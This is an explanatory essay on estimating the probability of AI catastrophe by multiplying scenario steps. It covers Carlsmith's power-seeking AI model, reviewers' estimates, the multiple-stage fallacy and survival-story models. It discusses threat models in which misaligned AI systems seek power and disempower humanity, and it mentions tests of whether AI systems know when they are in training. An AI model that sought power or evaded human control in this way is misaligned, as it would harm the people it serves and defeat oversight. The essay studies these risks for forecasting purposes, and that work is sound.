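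The product covers only catastrophes that involve all six steps. Somebody might, for instance, build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so his total covers less than many people's p(doom).

### From 5 percent to more than 10

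In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) explains why. His original estimate of 5 percent included a 35 percent chance that nobody would be able to build APS systems by 2070, so the risk if they could was 5 divided by 0.65, or about 8 percent. This implied that he would be about 92 percent sure that things would be all right even when he could see machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion. When he imagined being in that position, he expected to be a lot more frightened.

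If the probability of feasibility stays at 65 percent, a total above 10 percent requires a risk of more than 15 percent once such systems are feasible. Dividing a total by the probability of feasibility is a useful check on anyone's estimate, because it replaces a question about 2070 with one about a situation a person can try to picture. His reason for the higher total is less informative than his reasons for the original six probabilities, because it rests on how he expects to feel. The note also gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he now thinks are more likely.

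### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, for their own probabilities, and twelve of them let it publish their answers. It also paid Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, $231,000 for a second set of reviews. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The final round closed in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

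The table shows the superforecasters' medians, Carlsmith's original answers and those of the nine reviewers who gave a figure for each of the six premises. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the product of the other six.

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
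| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
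| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 |

Small differences in the answers compound into large differences in the total. If one person answers 80 percent to all six questions and another answers 60 percent, their totals are 26 percent and 4.7 percent. In practice, Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's, though Lifland's answer is five times as high on alignment difficulty and less than three times as high on every other premise. If they had agreed on alignment difficulty, their totals would still differ by a factor of about 15.

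The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a 42 percent chance of all being true, twice his 21 percent. They then gave the other three 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. The biggest difference is on disempowerment, where they said 5 percent and he said 40 percent. They mostly thought that people would contain the damage, so their low total doesn't imply doubt that powerful AI is coming or that it will be hard to align.

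Nate Soares, later a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagreed with Carlsmith in the other direction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he accepted that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that number "much too low". He answered a three-premise version much like the one in Carlsmith's appendix:

| | Feasibility | Alignment difficulty | Deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | Product |
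|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | 77% |

Soares's estimates also differ from Carlsmith's by the largest ratio on what happens after somebody deploys a dangerous system. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even if they got a warning. So the superforecasters and Soares, whose totals are hundreds of times apart, both differ from Carlsmith most over whether people could recover from a serious failure. That question is a crux, meaning a different answer would change their credence in the whole scenario.

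Alignment difficulty is the other main source of disagreement, and the largest single source of the gap between Carlsmith and the philosopher Thorstad, who gave that premise one chance in a thousand. Thorstad's answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone make his total 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his other four answers lower it only by a further factor of seven. Estimates differ much less on incentives. Apart from Thorstad, everyone in the larger table gave that premise between 50 and 90 percent.

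People with quite different views can arrive at nearly the same total. Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.2 percent, but Aschenbrenner got there partly by giving feasibility only 25 percent, while the superforecasters gave it 80 percent. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible and changed nothing else, his total would rise to 2.1 percent and theirs to less than 0.3 percent. All these answers are at least three years old, and several of the reviewers would probably give feasibility a higher figure today.

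The superforecasters' 0.2 percent also needs care because it is a product of medians. Their median answer for the whole scenario was 1 percent, five times as high. Multiplying the median answers can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three people answer two questions with 20 and 90 percent, 90 and 20 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. The median answer to each question is 20 percent, which gives a product of 4 percent, but the median of their own products is 18 percent. Some superforecasters may also have given a total that differed from the product of their own answers. Kokotajlo did so openly, giving 65 percent overall although his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent. In his review, he raised the worry that multiplying many steps produces totals that are too low.

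### A model of cybercrime

Carlsmith had to rely on judgment at every step. Cybercrime is a better-documented subject, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to build nine models of how AI might help attackers. Attacks happen again and again, so the models estimate yearly damage instead of the probability of a single event:

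expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold, to $101 million a year.

The chance of success is itself estimated with a conjunctive model. Murray and colleagues divided an attack into steps from a standard catalog of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines and stealing data. They assumed that failure at any necessary step ends the attack. An attacker who has completed one step must then have completed all the earlier ones, so when the experts estimated the chance of completing a step, they only had to assume success at the step before.

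The team took its figures for a world without useful AI from past attacks and had specialists check them. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the figures would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. The experts worked on one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave a second set.

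The experts gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of success at each step. They differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and these differences grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The team points out that part of the reason may be arithmetic, since an estimate of the number of attackers can increase tenfold, while a 60 percent chance of success can't even double. The wide spread still matters, because an expert who expects ten times as many attackers also gets ten times the total damage.

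The team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the team multiplied everything together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's, a difference the team would have missed by comparing only probabilities.

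For the other eight models, the team used only the language model's estimates. Two of the nine models, for elite state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, implied that the AI of October 2025 made attackers less dangerous. The team could look for the cause because it had every factor separately. One reason was the language model's reasoning that AI tools might mislead skilled hackers and slow them down. The other was unrelated to what AI can do for a hacker. The language model's ranges were narrower than those in the original data, so they left out some of the rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average.

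### Hidden assumptions

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly", and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Both published the steps mainly so that others could see their assumptions and say which they disagreed with.

The cybercrime models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond with better defenses. Both assumptions make the risk look higher. A reader who thinks safeguards would stop half of the attackers from using the AI can add a factor for that. Someone who saw only the final dollar figure would not know that the models had left safeguards out.

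Writing the steps down can also reveal that a step is vague. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel said he found it hard to put a probability on disempowerment because he wasn't sure what would count. He gave the example of *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's book about a world run by computer emulations of human brains. If such emulations gradually took over through voluntary trade, it's unclear whether humanity would have been disempowered. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and how far people intended the change, and accepted that this was a borderline case. Two reviewers could therefore expect the same future and still give this step very different probabilities.

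The catastrophe premise is mostly a question of values, where good forecasters have no obvious advantage. The superforecasters gave it 40 percent and Carlsmith gave it 95. He was reluctant to defer to them because he saw it as largely a matter of ethics. If they had accepted his 95 percent, the product of their medians would have risen from 0.2 to 0.5 percent without any change in what they expected to happen.

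Carlsmith's argument relies on the claim that gaining power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system with flawed objectives will tend to seek it. Garfinkel mainly objected to this part, which he found the least convincing, and he thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't behave that way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) starts from narrower claims, which it matches to Carlsmith's premises. These include whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in use, and whether capable, misaligned systems will seek power. Researchers can gather evidence on both by testing today's systems, but they can't test an overall probability for 2070 this way.

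## How multiplying steps can mislead in either direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky worried before Kokotajlo did that multiplying many steps produces totals that are too low. In an early 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing many stages an event has to pass through, giving each a cautious probability and multiplying them into a misleadingly small number.

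His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, ending with collecting enough delegates and winning at the convention, and gave him a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prices on betting markets implied 74 percent. Trump's eventual nomination does little to discredit the original 2 percent estimate, since events that unlikely happen one time in 50. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence of a mistake, because if the stages had been independent, passing four would have been no reason to expect him to pass the fifth.

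Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages tend to ignore how the stages are linked, avoid high probabilities and forget other routes to the outcome.

### Treating linked steps as separate

The chain rule multiplies the probabilities of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won several primaries.

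A made-up case shows how large the error can be. Maria is estimating the chance of a catastrophe that needs six steps. She thinks governments and AI companies are equally likely to be careless or competent. Each step has a 90 percent chance of following the one before if they are careless, and a 30 percent chance if they are competent. If she uses the average, 60 percent, for all six steps, she gets 4.7 percent. If she instead calculates the chance of all six steps in each case, she gets 53 percent and 0.07 percent, which average to about 27 percent.

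The probability that all six steps happen is 26.6 percent, almost six times as high as 4.7 percent. It is the average of 0.9⁶, or 53.1 percent, if people are careless, and 0.3⁶, or 0.07 percent, if they are competent. The 4.7 percent figure is too low because it ignores that each step that happens is a sign of carelessness, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Credence in carelessness before the step | Probability of the step | Product so far |
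|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 89.8% | 26.6% |

By the sixth step Maria should say about 90 percent.

Yudkowsky argues that even people who know the rule tend to revise too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. He criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. A reader of the post noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage go well. If they did go well, the reader argued, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody invents a way to revive people. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities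 were already conditional, but the reader doubted that anybody could make every such adjustment across some 30 probabilities.

Links between steps can also make a product too high. An AI disaster that does $1 trillion of damage might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make a complete loss of control less likely. Suppose that in half of the possible worlds the first step has a 90 percent chance and the second 30 percent, while in the other half the first has 30 percent and the second 90 percent. Each step averages 60 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 36 percent, but the actual chance of both steps happening is 27 percent.

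### Reluctance to say 95 percent

Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, while ten at 95 percent multiply to 60 percent. Many people are reluctant to say 95 percent about anything uncertain, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky points out that the market price for Trump's last two stages corresponded to about 90 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. He thinks those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up.

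A skeptic can lower the total probability by adding steps. Splitting one step into two shouldn't change the total, since one step at 64 percent is equivalent to two at 80 percent. But if a person answers 80 percent to whatever step they see, their total will fall from 80 percent to 64 percent when a single step is split in two. The problem gets worse with more steps. Someone who is 90 percent sure of an outcome that depends on 24 steps must give those steps an average of 99.6 percent.

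In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worried that Carlsmith's method had mostly determined his estimate. If people who want to look reasonable drift toward 50 percent on every step, a six-step argument will produce about 1.6 percent and a three-step argument 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent falls between the two.

Carlsmith's three-premise version is some evidence against this. It came to about 5 percent, as the six-premise version did, but drift toward the middle should have made it several times higher. The evidence isn't strong, because he may have chosen the three answers with the longer version in mind. Soares tried the test on himself. His three answers gave 77 percent, and his quick answers to all six premises gave 69 percent, which he took as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

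### Routes outside the chain

A product is the probability of one chain of events, and the outcome may be reachable without it. A disjunctive model allows for this by treating any one of several routes as enough. For two routes, the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models what happens after AI takes over, and assumes that humanity avoids doom only if the AI is both aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. If there is a 40 percent chance that the AI is misaligned, and a 30 percent chance that an aligned AI is not corrigible, the probability of doom after a takeover is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Someone who assumed that doom requires both failures, and that they are independent, would multiply 0.4 by 0.3 and get 12 percent.

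Models of a single takeover scenario often leave out gradual decline. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the total risk as the probability of an existential outcome that involves a civilization-scale catastrophe plus the probability of one that doesn't, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control. A model built around a single disaster in effect sets the second probability to zero.

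How much this matters depends on how likely the missing routes are. Eli Lifland's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 30 percent, but he put the chance of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at roughly 35 to 40 percent. The other routes therefore raised his total by between a sixth and a third, which is substantial but much smaller than the disagreements among Carlsmith's reviewers.

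### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule is a theorem, so it holds for any number of steps. Errors arise when people put in the wrong probabilities or treat the probability of one chain as the probability of the outcome. Kaufman made a similar defense of his cryonics estimate. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on his Facebook page recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into steps all the time, though this is only one person's recollection.

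Refusing to break a scenario into steps also has a drawback, because the person still makes assumptions about the steps but nobody can see them. For example, someone who gives a 50 percent probability to a scenario that needs six things to happen is assuming that each has, on average, about an 89 percent chance, given that the earlier ones happen.

Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined an estimate by a blogger who knew about the fallacy. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, listed five things that could prevent catastrophe from misaligned AI. He gave a 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70 percent that ordinary training makes them safe, 70 percent that better alignment methods work if ordinary training fails, 60 percent that people shut AI down after a near miss, and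 20 percent that AI can't overpower humanity. On these numbers, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog said he had conditioned each figure on the earlier safeguards failing, and that people often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Harms replied that calling a number conditional doesn't make it so. Bentham's Bulldog gave both ordinary training and better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of working. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, which is a reason to have less faith in the better methods. Lowering the second 70 percent to 40 would double the total to 5.2 percent. Harms also objected that the chain omits gradual disempowerment and deliberate misuse, although Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate 8 percent.

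### Experiments on stories and lists

Psychologists have found errors that bear on both sides of this argument. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one, the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

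Forecasters made the same mistake when Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean, which very high answers distort less than an ordinary average, was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it was less likely.

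Plausible details could make an account of an AI takeover easier for readers to believe. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps corrects for this, because an extra necessary step can never raise the product.

Lists of alternatives cause a different error. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it an average probability of 58 percent. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73 percent. Dividing unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and others raised the total from 32 to 53 percent. Tversky and Koehler called dividing a category in this way "unpacking".

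The unpacked answers for natural and unnatural deaths add up to 126 percent, so they can't all be right. About 92 percent of deaths were natural, so unpacking made the total for natural deaths more accurate and the total for unnatural deaths less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer list brings people closer to the truth about AI. It does suggest that someone who lists ten ways for AI to destroy humanity will give a higher p(doom) than someone who asks about destruction in general, and that listing ten ways to survive will lower it.

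### When safety needs many things to go right

The same arithmetic that gives skeptics a low risk of catastrophe can give a high one when applied to the steps necessary for survival. In an example from Soares, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and therefore a 77.5 percent chance of disaster.

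Soares said these were not his own numbers. He meant to show that Carlsmith had required many steps for catastrophe but only one lucky break for survival. Carlsmith had also restated his premises as hopeful claims, to counter people's habit of giving low probabilities to whatever claim they are asked about. Soares thought this did not address the number of steps, because any one of the hopeful claims was still enough for survival. Cautious answers of 50 percent to all six would therefore give survival a probability of 63/64, or about 98 percent.

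Carlsmith replied that the 22.5 percent figure depends on survival requiring all three conditions, which is far from certain. For instance, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If it had a 20 percent chance of surviving without all three, and was sure to survive with them, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2, or 38 percent. The number of steps should match the number of separate parts in the argument, and Carlsmith argued that some claims really do have many. His example was the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

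Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5 percent for survival add up to only 27.5 percent, when they should add up to 100. At least one of the two breakdowns must have left out important routes or used numbers that are far too low.

Lifland thought Carlsmith's framing also pushed estimates down by leading readers to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would take over. One safe system is not enough, because other developers can go on building dangerous ones. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players aim for positions they can confidently win from. Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers people, but he resisted a broader focus on good outcomes, which would bring in misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

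If 20 developers each have a 95 percent chance of never losing control of a dangerous system, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 36 percent. But developers use similar methods and learn from one another, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. The 36 percent is therefore too low, for the same reason that Maria's 4.7 percent was.

Harms gives a simpler case. Someone who knows little about the year 2093 might feel that a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence that year is reasonable. Applying the same estimate to each of 100 years produces a 63 percent chance of doom.

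### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. It counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. In the first story, a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the second, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the third, alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the fourth, oversight, people reliably detect and disable any that would destroy it.

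Destruction requires all four to fail. The table gives five imaginary people's probabilities for each story, assuming that the stories above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
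| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that factor to the probability of survival, which is 34 percent for the pessimist and 99.99 percent for the optimist, less than a factor of three apart. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. Her risk of destruction is between 32 and 81 percent, but they incorrectly give the lower bound as 24 percent.

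Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, that person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make such confidence hard to justify. For example, they argue that a ban would have to hold for thousands of years even though every country would gain by breaking it.

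Starting from survival doesn't automatically produce a high estimate of risk. The probability of destruction is still a product, in this case of each survival story's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, so every story added to the list makes it smaller. A fifth story with a 50 percent chance of working when the others fail would halve every total in the table. The estimate rises because readers have to defend each route to safety, when they might otherwise have taken safety for granted.

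In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that Cappelen and colleagues may have overlooked ways to survive, such as a world where many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, keep one another from taking over. They had classed this as a kind of oversight, but Dung argues that the label doesn't help if people don't think of such a world when they estimate the chance of oversight. The risk looks too high when people leave out survival stories and too low when they leave out routes to destruction. He therefore proposes treating an estimate based on survival stories as an upper bound and one based on routes to destruction as a lower bound. If the lower bound comes out higher than the upper, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

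This is a useful check, but the bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. A person who, out of optimism, gives each of four survival stories a 90 percent chance gets an "upper bound" of 0.01 percent, but the real risk could be far higher.

Kate Vredenburgh, also replying to the paper, used Kasirzadeh's distinction to question whether one story coming true would end the danger. If science stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, weaker systems could still spread through banks, armies and governments and make them fragile together. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen when many connected banks slowly lose their ability to absorb shocks, even if no single bank is all-powerful. If the moderate optimist, who gives a technical plateau 50 percent, saw a 4 percent chance of such a collapse given a plateau, that would add 2 points to the 6.25 percent.

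### A forecast of 0.4 percent

Estimates of catastrophe depend on forecasts of AI progress, which people also build by multiplying probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4 percent. They counted artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative only if it could do almost any valuable job, including physical ones, for no more than a person costs. Sanders later wrote that AGI short of this standard was much more likely by 2043, and that the two of them put the probability of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 percent.

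"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of steps covering software, hardware and the absence of major interruptions. The estimates range from 16 to 95 percent, with a geometric mean of about 58 percent, so cautious estimates near the middle could explain much of the low result. But Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders had considered how the steps were linked. When a reader objected that the steps were correlated, the reply was that the 46 percent estimate for expanding chip and power production already assumed success at the earlier steps, and would otherwise have been much lower.

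Other readers doubted that all the steps were necessary. One requirement in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* was that AI learn new tasks quickly, but a commenter expected AI to transform the economy well before it could learn as fast as a person. Christiano argued that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. That would raise the probabilities of several steps at once.

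The deadline is 17 years away, so none of the steps has failed, but there is now more evidence about several of them:

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments that used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert's (Jaffe and Sherburn, *TasteVal*) |
| Running costs below $25 for an hour of human-level work | Algorithms have been getting about six times as efficient each year (Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) |
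| Many more chips | The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| Capable, affordable robots | A humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success in a proof of concept (Google DeepMind) |
| No serious delay from regulation | The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, but they were back within three weeks (Lawfare) |

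The evidence on algorithms supports Christiano's objection and makes 0.4 percent look too low. The evidence on robots is weaker, since packing car parts is a small fraction of physical work. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that governments are willing to intervene.

Updating one step at a time would barely change the conclusion. If the step at 16 percent became certain, the total would rise to 2.5 percent. If the chip and power step also became certain, it would rise to 5.4 percent. A larger revision would depend on whether faster progress on one step also makes the others more likely.

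### How to break a scenario down

1. Define the outcome and the deadline, and write down an overall probability before splitting anything. If the product later turns out very different, find out which of the two to change.
2. Look for a cause that would affect several steps and make it a question of its own. Carlsmith suggests that a forecaster in 2015 should have asked directly whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Work out the total separately for each answer, then average the totals, weighted by how likely each answer is.
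3. Keep only steps that the outcome needs. If it could happen without a step, add a separate route.
4. Before estimating a step, imagine that the earlier ones have happened and think of the likeliest reason why. Be willing to say 97 percent.
5. Add the routes together, including gradual ones, and count any overlap once. Leave some probability for routes that nobody has listed.
6. Break survival down with the same care. Its probability and the probability of catastrophe have to add up to 100 percent if the two cover every possibility.
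7. Change each answer in turn to see which ones move the total most. Sean Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), presents an online tree of routes to an AI catastrophe where readers can enter their own probabilities and do this.

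## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster can break a scenario down carefully and still get a misleading number, because the argument may rest on a mistake that nobody has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for this. It discusses physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth, for which scientists had calculated extremely small probabilities. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound, rather than the overall probability.

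Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks the argument is 99 percent likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 1 percent if it weren't. Her total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the argument's own figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the second term. If the argument had produced one in a trillion instead, her total would still be about one in 10,000.

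David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six questions multiply to about 2 in 10 million. If he saw a 1 percent chance that he had misunderstood the whole problem, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, his total would be more than 400 times higher. This assumes that his six answers don't already include that doubt, since adding it again would count it twice.

The same correction also lowers very high estimates of risk. Suppose Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent came from a single argument. A reader who thinks that argument is 90 percent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 20 percent, gets 0.9 × 99.99 + 0.1 × 20, or about 92 percent. Humanity's chance of survival rises from 0.01 percent to about 8 percent. If the 99.99 percent already allows for the argument being wrong, and the risk would be 20 percent without the argument, the chance that the argument is wrong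 can be no more than one in 8,000.

Estimates nearer 50 percent usually change less. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate is flawed, and that the risk in that case is 10 percent. The total risk is then 6 percent.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often experts make serious mistakes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

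An argument can be wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

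Safety calculations go wrong too. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's 30 or so steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original estimate. Finding a flaw in a reassuring argument makes it less reassuring, but doesn't show that the danger is real.

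Arguments about what AI will do by 2050 have no comparable body of tested theory behind them, so putting the chance of a serious flaw at 1 percent would be optimistic for most of them.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes the confidence inside an argument from the confidence a person should have after allowing for the argument being wrong. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A person who sees that result should be less confident than that, because the programmer may have made a mistake or somebody may have swapped the candidates' names, and each of those happens more than one time in a billion.

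The model was the only reason to move so far from 50 percent, so any doubt about it should move the estimate of the incumbent's chance back toward what a person would have believed without it. This holds even if a mistake could just as easily have made that chance look too low.

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. The physics may support such a number, but nobody can be that sure they made no mistake in reaching it.

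Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong. In one of their examples, they raise a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone 90 percent sure that this increase was a mistake would still estimate about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Does every strange claim get a minimum probability?

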